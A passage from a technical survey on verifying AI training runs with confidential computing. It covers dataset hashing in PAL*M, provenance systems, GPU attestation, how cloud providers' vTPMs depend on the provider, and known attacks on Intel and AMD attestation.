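where h turns a record and its position in the dataset into a number, and q is a large prime (2,048 bits long in the prototype). In a toy version with q = 97, suppose three records hash to 5, 7 and 11. Their product is 385, which leaves a remainder of 94 whatever the order of multiplication. If the administrator replaces the middle record with one that hashes to 8, the product becomes 440 and the remainder 52. Including the position means that swapping two records on the disk changes the result as well.

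The auditor cannot tell from the final number in what order the training used the records, and has to infer it from the approved code and settings. Order matters because it can affect what a model learns. The method also requires the program to read every record exactly once. For programs that read only part of the dataset, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes that allows individual records to be checked separately but takes longer as the dataset grows.

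A regulator might know a public dataset only by its ordinary hash. PAL\*M can issue a separate attestation that the ordinary hash and the multiset hash came from the same data. This took 337.5 seconds for 1% of BookCorpus, a collection of unpublished novels, but later runs on the same data can reuse the attestation.

### What PAL\*M costs

Chantasantitam and colleagues tested the system on a server with an Intel Xeon processor and one NVIDIA H100 GPU in confidential mode. The virtual machine had 32 virtual processors and 128 GB of memory. They trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on all of BookCorpus, and fine-tuned three newer models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. They ran each experiment five times. The table gives some of their average times and shows the added time as a percentage of the time taken without PAL\*M's measurements.

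| Operation | Without measurements | With measurements | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train GPT-2, data in memory | 401.60 min | 401.65 min | 0.01% |
| Train GPT-2, data on disk | 401.20 min | 425.03 min | 5.9% |
| Fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B, data on disk | 258.07 min | 261.74 min | 1.4% |
| Test Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU questions, data on disk | 7.80 min | 8.78 min | 12.6% |
| Compute statistics of BookCorpus, data on disk | 331.73 min | 576.97 min | 73.9% |

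The paper's own percentages are lower because they divide the added time by the total time, including the measurements. The added time is 5.61 percent of that total for training with data on disk and 42.5 percent for computing the BookCorpus statistics. The abstract gives an overhead of less than 11 percent for common operations, but the tables show 11.39 percent for a chat session. Both columns come from a machine already running in confidential mode, so the figures exclude the overhead of confidential computing itself.

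Hashing takes about 2.4 milliseconds per record, regardless of the operation. Training GPT-2 takes 43 milliseconds of computation per record and fine-tuning Llama takes 311, so hashing takes a smaller share of the time as models grow. GPT-2's records were sequences of 1,024 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads). At the same rate, one processor core would need about 276 days to hash 10 trillion tokens, but 1,000 virtual machines using one core each could split the work, with each spending under seven hours on hashing.

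The dataset's hash identifies the data but doesn't describe its contents. PAL\*M can provide more information by attesting other operations on the same dataset, such as a count of word frequencies or the conversion of raw text into training records. A regulator might similarly ask a developer to run an approved filter for weapons-related documents inside the confidential VM, and accept the signed result without receiving the documents. The filter could still miss some of these documents or flag unrelated ones.

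Chantasantitam and colleagues modeled the protocol in the Tamarin Prover, a program that searches for ways to defeat a protocol, and proved that an attacker who controls the host and the network cannot forge or alter the evidence undetected. The proof assumes that Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware works as intended, and it excludes side channels and physical attacks. If the attacker loads a virtual machine image with a backdoor, the verifier can detect it because its measurement differs from that of the approved image. The verifier must have approved a particular image, since `Train` in the formula means whatever training code that image contains.

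### Provenance across a model's life

A finished model may be the product of many operations at several companies. Verifiers can link PAL\*M's attestations by matching the output hash of one operation to the input hash of the next. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) covers the whole sequence, from data processing through training and evaluation to deployment. It requires that every step that changes a dataset or model produce an authenticated record, and that verifiers be able to detect missing or out-of-order steps. The companies that run the computing services install a client for a *transparency service*, which keeps the information verifiers need.

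Atlas combines TEEs with provenance records, using techniques from C2PA, a standard for recording the origin and editing history of photographs and other media. Its threat model suits an audit fairly well, because the developer, the computing provider and the websites that distribute models may all be dishonest and may collude. A developer might, for instance, leave a dataset out of the declared inputs. However, Spoczynski and colleagues trust the transparency service and assume that the verifiers are honest. If the cloud company ran that service in the in-house case, an auditor would have to trust the company's own record of its model's history.

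Atlas's two case studies fine-tune existing models, BERT and a bge-reranker. Chantasantitam and colleagues object to using Atlas for large training runs because it leaves GPU execution outside the trusted part of the system and hashes files as a whole. A whole-file hash would not reveal that someone altered a record on disk while the training run was reading the file.

On *AIBoMGen*'s platform, which uses no TEE, a worker program downloads the inputs, trains the model in a restricted container, hashes the dataset, model, metrics and logs, and signs the list of hashes. Producing the record took less than 0.4 seconds on average, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. The worker rejects malformed data but cannot detect poisoned data if it is correctly formatted.

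The platform signs everything with one key of its own. That signature could be somewhat credible if an independent body ran the platform, and *AIBoMGen* suggests the backing of a government consumer protection agency. But a developer would have to move its training to the platform and accept the platform's fixed workflows.

### Does a vTPM quote cover the GPUs?

The GPU has its own firmware, keys and attestation report, so a vTPM quote contains nothing about the GPU unless software in the virtual machine adds that information to the registers.

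In NVIDIA's GPU attestation, as Schambach and colleagues describe it, the confidential VM sends the GPU a nonce. The GPU returns the nonce with measurements of its state, signed by an attestation key that it derives when it starts. A permanent identity key inside the chip certifies the attestation key. The verifier checks this chain of certificates and uses NVIDIA's online service to check whether any have been revoked. It then reads the versions of the driver and the GPU's start-up firmware, downloads NVIDIA's expected measurements for those versions and compares them with the report. The VM and the GPU also establish a shared secret key to encrypt the data that passes between them.

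The GPU's attestation report lets an auditor conclude that the GPU is genuine, that it runs in confidential mode and that its firmware has the expected measurements. It does not list the calculations the GPU performed. H100 chips have counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and power use. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) warns that software can reach these counters through firmware interfaces and that NVIDIA designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering. For now, an auditor has to infer the GPU's work from the attested program that directed it.

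The two kinds of evidence must be joined. PAL\*M includes the GPU's token among the measurements in the confidential VM's attestation report. EnclaveX sends the processor's and the GPU's reports to one service, which issues a signing key only if it accepts both.

A vTPM could follow the same pattern, although neither system tests this. Software in the virtual machine would hash the GPU's report, extend a PCR with the hash and store the full report in the log. The next quote would cover the hash. The auditor would check the processor's signature to establish that the vTPM was genuine, and would also check the vTPM's signature on the quote and NVIDIA's certificates for the GPU's report.

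If the quote and the GPU's report both included the auditor's nonce, they would show that both were recent, but not that this GPU was attached to this virtual machine. A colluding developer could present a genuine report from a GPU in another server. To prevent this, the approved software must take the report only from the GPU it has set up the encrypted connection with. The formal proof of PAL\*M assumes this connection and treats the GPU and the virtual machine as a single trusted unit.

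Collecting the reports takes little time. Schambach and colleagues measured 1.16 seconds for the processor and GPU together, and another 0.015 seconds for the application. However, their test used a pre-production Intel system whose report the standard software could not verify, so they skipped that check. They also skipped the GPU measurements that their verifier did not recognize.

Confidential mode slows a workload more than attestation does. Schambach and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on an H200 GPU and found that throughput was 62.8 percent lower than on an unprotected machine for single requests, and 35.0 percent lower for batches of 64. The delay comes from encrypting and copying data between the processor and the GPU, so it takes up a smaller share of the total time when the GPU has more to compute. They did not measure training. Training often uses large batches, which should reduce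 the slowdown, but it may also move more data.

### Checking an untrusted GPU's work

An auditor could also check a sample of the GPU's results instead of trusting the GPU. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* applies this to differential privacy, a method that adds random noise during training so the finished model reveals little about any one person in the data. The noise makes the model less accurate, which gives a developer a reason to claim the protection without fully applying it.

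At each step, the GPU calculates a gradient, the set of adjustments that should improve the model. It has to submit the gradient before the TEE decides at random whether to check that step. If it does, the TEE recalculates the gradient on the same data and compares the two. The TEE itself generates the noise and updates the trusted copy of the model. With p as the chance of a check and M as the number of falsified steps, the chance of catching at least one is

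`1 − (1 − p)^M`

At p = 0.1, the system detects 50 falsified steps with a probability of 99.5 percent, 10 steps with 65 percent and a single step with 10 percent. The researchers chose 50 as their threshold because, in the attacks they tried, falsifying that many steps improved the model by at most about 2.3 percentage points. That threshold is reassuring if the auditor's concern is a developer who wants a somewhat more accurate model, but less so if it is a backdoor or the exposure of one person's data, since a few well-chosen steps might be enough. Under the paper's worst-case formula, the loss of privacy could be far larger than in its experiments.

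An honest GPU's gradient rarely matches the TEE's exactly, because the two chips round numbers differently. The TEE must allow small differences, and a dishonest GPU could hide small changes among them. The system therefore adds up the differences it tolerates on checked steps and stops the run if the total passes a limit. Like a vTPM, it also needs rollback protection, because the TEE records failed checks in its sealed state, and restoring an earlier state could erase the record.

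The tests used one NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 GPU without a TEE, and an AMD confidential VM with 64 virtual processors. At p = 0.1, the checks added 4.4 to 14.9 percent to training time on language tasks. Training entirely inside the confidential VM would have taken 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as on the GPU.

If the 64 processors take 8 to 9.2 times as long as the GPU for each step, recalculating a tenth of the steps keeps them busy for 80 to 92 percent of the run. Checking one GPU would therefore use most of the processor time of one large virtual machine, which suggests that a run on 1,000 similar GPUs would need close to 1,000 such machines. When the researchers raised p to 0.15, the processors began to fall behind and the overhead on language tasks rose to as much as 30.2 percent.

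Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, avoid the slow processor by repeating steps on the accelerators themselves. They want researchers to be able to check one another's published results without retraining the models. The system keeps a signed chain of records, one for each update of the model. Each record contains a hash of the step's training data and compact fingerprints of the model and the optimizer's state before and after the step. The fingerprint after one step must match the fingerprint before the next, so a developer cannot insert a different model between two records undetected. The system also replays about 1 percent of the steps to check that the declared calculation leads from one state to the other.

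The model's fingerprint is the product of its weights and a fixed set of vectors, which is quick enough to compute at every update. A change to only a few weights would almost certainly alter the fingerprint. A change spread over many weights might be designed to leave the fingerprint intact, but it is more likely to show up in a replay. If replay were the only defense, replaying a random 1 percent of steps would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 100 falsified steps, and a 95 percent chance with 300.

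The system's chain of data hashes can show whether a particular text was used in training, which a single dataset hash cannot. A verifier with full access to the data and the model can also check that a text was left out. Liu and Sharma trained models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For a 2.02-billion-parameter model on two GPUs, the system increased training time by up to 19 percent and memory use by up to 11 percent.

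The main weakness of Liu and Sharma's scheme for an audit is that the program that signs the records runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma protect the program by obfuscation, which makes code hard to understand or modify, and assume that a trainer with ordinary user-level control cannot copy or imitate it. A cloud administrator has more control than that and, in the collusion case, has weeks to study the program. Running the program in a confidential VM, with a vTPM to record which version started, would replace that assumption with trust in the processor. This setup would not require trust in the GPU's own attestation, but Liu and Sharma have not tested it.

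### From one GPU to a cluster

A large training run uses thousands of GPUs that constantly exchange gradients. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that GPU confidential computing did not yet support work spread over several GPUs, and concluded that TEEs were better suited to limited checks on a single GPU than to attesting a full training run. He took the claim about multi-GPU support from earlier work by Petrie and colleagues, who also wrote that NVIDIA had suggested its next generation of chips would add it.

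*Towards TEE-Certified DP*, by contrast, describes multi-GPU TEE support as available, but only on recent platforms. It names NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 as one that has full confidential computing across processor and GPU. Blackwell is the generation after the H100 and H200, so Ansari's statement may be true of those chips but out of date for newer ones. However, the paper includes no measurements of a B200, so it doesn't show how well this support works on a cluster.

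The published tests are small compared with a frontier training run. The overheads in this table are measured against different baselines, so they indicate the order of magnitude but don't support a ranking.

| System | GPUs in the test | GPU inside a TEE? | Work | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL\*M | One H100 | Yes | Training a 124-million-parameter model | 0.01% to 5.9% of time, on top of confidential mode |
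| EnclaveX | One H200 | Yes | Answering prompts only | 35.0% to 62.8% of throughput, from confidential mode |
| *Towards TEE-Certified DP* | One RTX PRO 6000 | No | Fine-tuning GPT-2 and RoBERTa | 4.4% to 14.9% of time |
| Training Witnesses | Two H100s | No | Training a 2-billion-parameter model | Up to 19% of time |

Each of these tests ran at most one GPU inside a TEE, although current hardware supports more. The overheads above therefore may not hold for a cluster, where traffic between GPUs would also need protection.

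Gathering the evidence would be relatively easy. In a run with 1,000 virtual machines and eight GPUs per machine, the auditor would receive 8,000 GPU reports. Each machine would finish in about 10 seconds if it attested its GPUs one after another at the speed of EnclaveX's test. Each machine could also compute PAL\*M's hash for its own share of the dataset. Multiplying the results would give the hash of the whole dataset, as long as every record kept its original position number.

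The gradients are harder to account for. In ordinary distributed training, each machine calculates gradients from its own data, and every machine applies the combined result. If 999 machines are attested and one is not, that one can send gradients calculated from undeclared data, and the others will apply them to their copies of the model. The 999 attestations would still be accurate about the software and data on those machines, but the declared data would no longer account for the finished model.

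To fix this, the approved software could accept gradients only over encrypted connections from machines it has attested. The auditor could then review a single rule in the software instead of tracing each exchange. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave distributed training to future work and list corrupted machines and the complexity of verification among the open problems. Even with this rule, the attestations would cover only the machines that joined the declared run, so an auditor who wants to know total compute would still have to find out what the company's other chips were doing.

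## Do today's clouds leave the provider out of the trusted parties?

Research designs such as SVSM-vTPM keep the provider out of the trusted parties, but a developer who rents machines for a training run has to use the confidential VMs and vTPMs that cloud companies sell. In March 2025 Eisoldt and colleagues examined five services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and all five required the customer to trust the provider as well as the maker of the processor. They put the three companies' shares of the cloud market at 31, 20 and 12 percent.

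### How the study judged the services

Eisoldt and colleagues treated the provider as the adversary but trusted the hardware's design and implementation, and they left side channels and service interruptions out of scope. Gematik, which certifies digital health systems in Germany, already relies on confidential computing to exclude the provider. It requires TEEs for electronic patient records and several other uses, where the infrastructure provider must be technically unable to build user profiles or reach the cryptographic keys.

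The study's criteria form three groups. *Identity* covers which hardware key signs the evidence and whether customers can tell their own virtual machine from an impostor. *Metrics* covers what the measurements include, who takes them and whether an outsider can reproduce them. The last group covers which parts of the *trusted computing base* (all the hardware and software the protection depends on) customers can verify and which they have to take on trust.

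The five services were Azure's confidential VMs and confidential containers, Amazon's confidential VMs, and two kinds of Google confidential VM. One of the Google VMs used Intel TDX, and the other four services used AMD SEV-SNP. The study left out Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, where Amazon is both the hardware vendor and the cloud provider, and Azure's Intel machines, which were still in preview.

In the AMD virtual machines, the launch measurement covered only the provider's firmware. Measured direct boot can extend it to the kernel, the initial file system and the start-up settings. The host's software hashes these and places the hashes in a table inside the firmware, so the processor measures them too. But the firmware must support this, and none of the providers let customers choose their own firmware. The record of the operating system therefore depended on a vTPM.

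The narrow measurement also made impersonation possible. Two virtual machines with the same firmware but different operating systems have the same launch measurement, so a customer could use a tampered machine without noticing. Only Google's Intel service gave each machine a distinctive measurement at start-up, because Intel's additional registers also record the operating system.

### Why closed firmware brings the provider back

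Everything a vTPM records depends on the firmware, which takes the first measurements. Suppose a provider wrote firmware that reported the hash of an approved kernel while starting a different one. The processor would measure this firmware accurately and sign the result. If the provider also published the firmware's hash as the expected value, the auditor would find that the two hashes match.

According to slides from a 2024 talk at FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, the problem extends to any trusted software vendor, who could supply a malicious program along with its correct hash.

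With a *reproducible build*, anyone who compiles the published source code gets a bit-for-bit identical file. As with SVSM-vTPM's open-source module, an auditor can then compute the expected measurement without relying on the provider's list of hashes.

Publishing the source isn't enough, because two builds of the same code often differ. According to a talk abstract from the Linux Plumbers Conference (2026), an ordinary build of the Linux kernel includes the time, the names of the user and computer that built it, and temporary signing keys, each of which changes the final hash. The speakers write that without reproducible builds, attestation is no longer proof and has to be taken on trust. They removed such differences one subsystem at a time and had a working proof of concept by October 2026.

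An auditor could avoid part of the problem by building the training image and requiring the developer to use it. The auditor could then trust the image, but other parties to a treaty would have to trust the auditor's build unless they could reproduce it. This approach also doesn't address firmware that the customer cannot replace.

Practical CoCo's *Reproducibility*, an online guide to confidential computing, places most cloud providers' firmware at R0, the bottom of its R0 to R4 scale, where the user has to trust the supplier blindly. At R1, the source is readable, but outsiders can't confirm that it matches the running program. At R4, anyone can rebuild the software and get the identical hash.

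### Microsoft: a vTPM inside the confidential VM

Azure's design looks most like the research designs. A software layer called a *paravisor* runs inside the confidential VM at a higher privilege level than the guest operating system. Microsoft gives each VM its own vTPM in this layer, which is shielded from the guest and the host much as SVSM-vTPM's service module is.

The weakness in 2025 was that the paravisor and the guest firmware were closed source, so no customer could reproduce their measurements (Eisoldt et al.). An auditor could establish that a genuine AMD processor had started Microsoft's paravisor, but had to trust Microsoft about how the vTPM inside it behaved.

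The origin of the vTPM's attestation key was also unclear. AMD's report covered a hash of data that included the key, which is the right way to tie the key to the machine. Microsoft issued the key's certificate, but Eisoldt and colleagues found little documentation of the certificate authority. They could not determine how the key was generated or confirm that it was linked to the vTPM's endorsement key. An auditor therefore could not rule out that a copy of the key existed outside the virtual machine.

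The study also criticized the age of the evidence. The paravisor requested one AMD report at boot and stored it in the vTPM. Customers received this cached copy and could not add their own nonce. A fresh TPM quote would show that the attestation key was currently in use, but the key persists across restarts, so a report from an earlier boot could refer to the same key.

Microsoft's design reference suggests a remedy. It lists a 64-byte space in the vTPM for data that the caller wants to add to the *runtime data*, whose hash goes into the hardware report. If the paravisor requests a new report whenever the caller's data changes, a verifier's nonce placed there would show that the hardware report is recent, as well as the quote.

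Azure's confidential containers avoided the cached report, since privileged containers could request reports directly from the hardware. Customers could also write a policy specifying which container images, commands and settings to allow, and AMD's report included the policy's hash. This would be useful evidence about a training run, because an auditor could approve one policy and check the report for its hash. However, Microsoft's closed guest software enforced the policy, so the auditor could confirm which policy the customer had chosen but would have to trust Microsoft that it was enforced.

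Microsoft has since opened some of this code. *Announcing general availability of Azure Intel® TDX confidential VMs* (simranparkhe, 2026), a company post from February 26, describes the Intel machines as the first Azure confidential VMs to use OpenHCL, an open-source paravisor. At launch they were available in two regions of the western United States. Auditors can now read the paravisor's source, which they could not do in March 2025. Practical CoCo still rates OpenHCL only R1, so reading the source does not show what Azure is running. The announcement also implies that Azure's AMD machines, the ones in the study, had not yet moved to OpenHCL.

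Intel's four runtime registers could have reduced reliance on the paravisor's vTPM. But when Suzaki tested Azure's Intel machines shortly before their general release, all four registers contained zeros and Azure did not provide the matching event log, so the record of the operating system still had to come from the vTPM.

Azure customers can also choose an ephemeral vTPM, which discards its keys at shutdown. Loutfi (2023) announced this option for Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, in *Ubuntu Confidential VMs on Azure*, and recommends it for customers who want to attest the whole software stack without trusting the cloud provider. That recommendation goes too far for a vTPM in closed firmware, because discarding the keys does not show that the code handled them properly while it ran.

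### Amazon: open firmware and a vTPM on the outside

By contrast, Amazon's firmware for AMD confidential VMs was open source. Among the five services, it was the only firmware whose measurement Eisoldt and colleagues judged reproducible. Customers could also request AMD reports directly and include a nonce.

But the AMD report covered only the firmware. Amazon's vTPM, NitroTPM, could record the operating system, but it ran outside the confidential VM and depended on Amazon's hypervisor. Customers could not easily compute an expected hash for the operating system, because a closed Amazon tool modified their image before launch and they could not export the result. They could set up Secure Boot with their own keys, but the firmware loaded those settings after the launch measurement, so changing them did not affect the measurement.

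In September 2025, AWS introduced *instance attestation*, which lets customers prove that a running machine is configured to give their own administrators no access (AWS, 2025). Customers could already configure machines this way but could not prove it. The feature also works on machines with GPUs and other AI chips. An auditor would want a training run to use this kind of image, with no remote sessions and a known hash.

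Customers build the image themselves, and AWS's *Attestable AMIs* explains that they calculate its expected measurements at the same time. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* describes how one PCR can cover the whole image. The boot program contains hashes of the software it may load later and will not load anything that does not match. The hash of the boot program in PCR4 therefore identifies the rest of the code, and PCR12 covers the settings passed to the program at start-up.

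This answers the study's objection that nobody could measure the guest operating system, but Amazon remains a trusted party because its Nitro hypervisor signs the document. The certificate chain described in AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* ends at an Amazon root certificate with a 30-year lifetime. Two registers, PCR0 and PCR1, would normally hold measurements of the early boot code, which Amazon controls. They hold constant values instead, so that Amazon can update the code without disrupting its customers' checks. An auditor therefore couldn't tell from those registers whether Amazon had replaced the code.

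On an AMD confidential VM, an auditor might try to combine the two kinds of evidence by having the guest put the hash of its AMD report in the user data field of the Amazon document. The hash would link the two documents, and AMD would vouch for the firmware, but the measurement of the operating system would still come only from Amazon.

Instance attestation is more useful if the auditor distrusts the developer but regards Amazon as neutral, because the developer cannot rewrite NitroTPM's registers or sign with its key, even with full control of the guest. That advantage disappears if Amazon colludes with the developer.

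### Google: three signing sources

Eisoldt and colleagues could find no information on how Google's vTPM worked and assumed it ran outside the confidential VM. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* supports the assumption. The host's hypervisor manages the vTPM, the guest contains the virtual firmware, and Google controls both.

Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists three sources that can sign a report: Google's vTPM, AMD's security processor and Intel's TDX module. The vTPM covers the bootloader and the integrity of the kernel. AMD's processor covers the hardware and firmware environment, so an auditor who wants a record of the kernel on an AMD machine has to accept Google's signature for it. Google calls this a hybrid of hardware and software attestation.

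On Google's Intel machines, the runtime registers cover everything that starts after the firmware, and software can extend the last register. A training job could therefore record the hash of its script there and obtain a quote rooted in Intel's hardware, without a vTPM. For this reason, Google Cloud leaves the vTPM out of the trusted computing base on these machines unless the customer runs software that needs a TPM.

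This arrangement does more than the others described here to leave the provider out of the trusted parties, but it does not do so completely. Google's virtual firmware submits the first measurements to the runtime registers, which cannot verify that the values are correct.

Customers must still trust Google for the firmware. Google Cloud's *Verify a Confidential VM instance's firmware* explains how to check the firmware against a *launch endorsement*, a file in which Google signs the expected measurements. Customers can also download the firmware binary and hash it. A specialist can examine its machine code, though this is slow, but having the binary doesn't let anyone confirm that it was built from particular source code. In 2025, someone asked on the Google Cloud Community forum whether Google published the source in a form that would reproduce the binary, and the accepted answer was "not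 currently." The answer mentioned signed records of the build process as a nearer goal. With those records, customers would have to trust Google's build system instead of the finished binary.

Like Amazon, Google keeps some vTPM values stable. The virtual firmware may change when a machine resets, but PCR0 stays the same, so an auditor who looked only at vTPM quotes could miss a firmware update that AMD's or Intel's measurement would reveal.

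Suzaki found another reason why Amazon's and Google's vTPMs sit outside the AMD virtual machine's protection. Both clouds ran the guest operating system at privilege level 0, which left no higher level inside the machine for a protected vTPM. Japan's Sakura cloud ran it at level 2. Sakura's service is therefore closer to SVSM-vTPM than Amazon's or Google's, although a protected level alone does not establish who can reproduce the code running there.

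### What had changed by 2026

The table combines the 2025 findings with the providers' later documents. "Firmware" includes Azure's paravisor.

| Service | Date of evidence | Where the vTPM runs | Who certifies its key | Who can reproduce the firmware | Who can verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure on AMD | March 2025 | Inside the confidential VM, in a closed paravisor | Microsoft; AMD's report also covers the key's hash | Microsoft | Microsoft or the customer |
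| Azure on Intel | February 2026 | Inside the confidential VM, in OpenHCL | Microsoft, if it follows the AMD service | Outsiders can read the paravisor's source but cannot confirm the build | Microsoft, Intel or the customer |
| Amazon on AMD | March 2025 | Outside the confidential VM | Amazon | Anyone | The customer |
| Amazon's instance attestation | September 2025 to 2026 | Outside the guest, in Amazon's Nitro system | Amazon | The registers for Amazon's boot code are constant; customers can reproduce their own image's values | Amazon's key service, or anyone with Amazon's root certificate |
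| Google on AMD | 2025 to 2026 | Outside the confidential VM, under Google's hypervisor | Google | Google | Google or the customer |
| Google on Intel | 2025 to 2026 | Outside the confidential VM, but attestation does not require it | Google; Intel certifies the hardware's key | Google | Google, Intel or the customer |

Microsoft's code has become more open, Amazon's record has become more complete, and Google now describes its role in more detail. But in every row, an auditor still has to trust the provider for at least one part of the evidence about the operating system.

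### Who runs the verifier

The provider's verification service is the easiest dependency to remove. Microsoft runs Azure Attestation in an enclave that signs its results with a self-signed certificate, which includes Intel-backed evidence that the enclave is genuine. But the enclave's code was closed, so Eisoldt and colleagues could check its measurement only against a value Microsoft supplied.

Microsoft now records its signed releases of Azure Attestation in a public ledger that nobody can edit undetected. This makes it harder to secretly give one auditor a special version, because that version's signature would either appear in the ledger or be noticeably missing. The ledger does not show what the code does, and it covers only Azure Attestation and three other services. It does not cover the paravisor, which matters more for a vTPM's evidence.

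Google Cloud offers customers its own verification service "if your trust model allows it," but an auditor who regards the provider as the adversary should not use it. Suzaki checked AMD reports from Amazon, Azure, Google and Sakura with open-source tools, so an independent verifier is practical. Azure's Intel machines also support Intel's verification service, which Microsoft recommends to companies that want attestation independent of the cloud operator.

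Microsoft and Google pass along some of the certificates needed to check the processor's signature. This creates little risk of forgery, because AMD or Intel has signed the certificates and the auditor can check those signatures. Withholding the certificates would only delay the check.

An independent verifier will still see attestation failures with innocent causes. Google Cloud warns that attestation of NVIDIA GPUs may fail because one measurement does not match. Until a fix is available, it recommends fully stopping the virtual machine and starting it again. If the verifier ignored this mismatch, it would also accept a real alteration that produced the same mismatch, but rejecting it could interrupt a long training run.

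### Why the providers kept control

Eisoldt and colleagues suggest several causes but don't claim to know which of them shaped a particular service. One is that the US CLOUD Act lets the authorities compel providers to disclose data on their servers, wherever the servers are. Another is that customers may lack the skills or resources to supply and maintain their own firmware.

The providers' documents partly support the practical explanation. Both Amazon and Google say they keep certain measurements stable so that updates don't break customers' checks. This is reasonable for a customer that wants its database to restart after a security update, but an auditor would rather have the check fail and then learn what had changed.

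The study's remaining explanation is that customers such as banks looking for money laundering, or drug companies pooling research data, may worry mainly about one another and treat the cloud as neutral. Closed firmware does them little harm as long as the provider stays neutral. An audit has no such neutral party if the developer owns the cloud it trains on. If the developer is a customer, the auditor has to decide whether the provider would risk its wider business to help one client deceive a regulator. That risk may be a good reason to trust the provider, but relying on it is a commercial judgment that a signature can't prove.

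### Which processor signed the report?

AMD's reports can also help an auditor find out which machines took part in a run, but how much they help depends on which of two keys signs them. The Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) comes from secrets unique to one processor, and reports signed with it identify that chip. The Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) comes from a seed that AMD maintains for a particular cloud provider, and reports signed with it identify the provider.

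*SNPGuard* (2024), which presents an attestation tool built from open-source software, explains that either the VCEK or the VLEK can sign a report. AMD certifies both keys, so both show that the hardware is genuine. Providers may prefer the VLEK because it keeps the identity behind a virtual machine's reports the same when the machine moves between servers. In Suzaki's tests, Amazon used the VLEK, while Azure, Google and Sakura used the VCEK.

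Suppose an auditor requests reports from 1,000 virtual machines in a training run. If VCEKs sign the reports and they contain 250 different chip identifiers, at least 250 processors took part. The auditor can also check whether the same chips appear in another declared run. If VLEKs sign the reports, the auditor learns that all 1,000 reports came from AMD processors enrolled by Amazon, but cannot tell whether there were 250 processors or 1,000.

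The auditor should count chip identifiers instead of keys. Both kinds of key depend on the version of the processor's firmware, so an update gives the same chip a new VCEK. Google Cloud says these updates can happen at any time. During a 30-day run, one processor could sign reports with two or more keys, and an auditor who counted keys would mistake it for several processors.

A VCEK identifies a chip without showing who owns it or where it is. A VLEK gives the provider's name, but not the building. Google has started to publish the locations of its Intel machines, according to its *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*. Intel's certificate contains an identifier for the physical platform, which the auditor looks up in a public Google registry. The registry lists the machine's location and the date Google last provisioned its attestation certificates. The sample entry gives the location as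 "us-central1," a region rather than a particular data center.

Google also ties the report to one virtual machine. It puts a hash in a field of the Intel quote called MR_OWNER:

`MR_OWNER = SHA-384(instance ID, project number, zone)`

The auditor recomputes the hash from the identity the developer declared. If a developer submitted a quote from another virtual machine, the recomputed hash would not match. This prevents the impersonation that Eisoldt and colleagues described, provided that Google assigns the identities honestly.

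In the in-house case, Google would assign the identities and keep the registry for its own training run. An auditor could save a copy of the registry before the run and check for later changes. But the copy would not show whether the original entries were true, because Intel's signature covers the platform's identifier, not the location Google gives for it.

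## What if the administrator can reach the hardware?

Encrypted memory and signed reports protect much less against someone who can open the server, so an auditor has a security reason to ask where the processor is. An engineer who runs a cloud's hypervisor needs only software privileges and may never enter the data center, but the company that owns the building can send people to any of its machines for as long as they need.

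Asad and colleagues distrust the cloud company as operator of the hypervisor but trust it as host of the hardware, though they note that one company usually plays both roles. They also distrust technicians who handle switched-off machines, but they leave it to the host's own security to protect running ones. If the provider is the adversary, the auditor is therefore relying on the adversary to protect the running machines.

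The arrangement works better against a rogue employee than against the company itself. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's data centers. An administrator acting alone would struggle to get past these controls, and a physical attack there would involve several people who knew about it, any of whom might report it. If the company wants to deceive the auditor, its managers can authorize physical access. They would still need everyone involved to keep quiet, which is a deterrent, but an auditor cannot measure how strong it is.

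### What the chip makers exclude

According to *Proof of Cloud* and SecurityWeek, in 2025 researchers with physical access to servers and less than $1,000 of equipment obtained attestation keys from current Intel processors, broke the protection of AMD processors, and showed that the attacks also affected NVIDIA's GPU attestation. NVIDIA's scheme depends on the confidential VM being genuine, so an auditor who accepts a fake VM may also accept false claims about its GPU.

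Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected, and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD takes the same position and plans no mitigations. It also reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research, but this is weak reassurance in an audit, because a company that attacked its own machines would have no victim to report it.

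These servers will probably stay vulnerable for as long as they run. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) says that a full repair would require changes to the encryption hardware inside the processor, and considers it unrealistic to wait for them. Intel (2025) states that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against physical attackers and does not protect against alteration or replay. An optional integrity mode on some newer Xeons adds protection against one type of attack. Intel advises anyone relying on its attestation to understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust, which an auditor can do only by finding out who guards the machines.

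AMD has fixed some physical weaknesses even though its threat model excludes them. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* recommends firmware updates for another flaw that requires physical access and affects EPYC server processors including the 7003, 8004 and 9004 series. Current AMD firmware also checks for one kind of memory tampering at start-up and records in the attestation report that the check finished, as Asad and colleagues describe. An auditor should reject reports without this entry, but its presence rules out only that kind of tampering.

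Software access alone has also been enough to break attestation on one older generation of processors. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) reported in May that someone with full software control of the host could obtain the root attestation secret of an AMD EPYC 7003 (Milan) processor and forge valid reports for any firmware version. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes the underlying weakness as a legacy problem that firmware has mitigated since 2021, and AMD told the researchers that it saw no need for further action.

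AMD's answer may satisfy a company that installs its own firmware, but an auditor learns the firmware version from the attestation report, where anyone with the root secret can falsify it. The auditor would do better to refuse all evidence from Milan processors. A forger could not easily pass off a Milan processor as one from another generation, because AMD certifies each processor family through a separate intermediate key.

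### False evidence that passes every check

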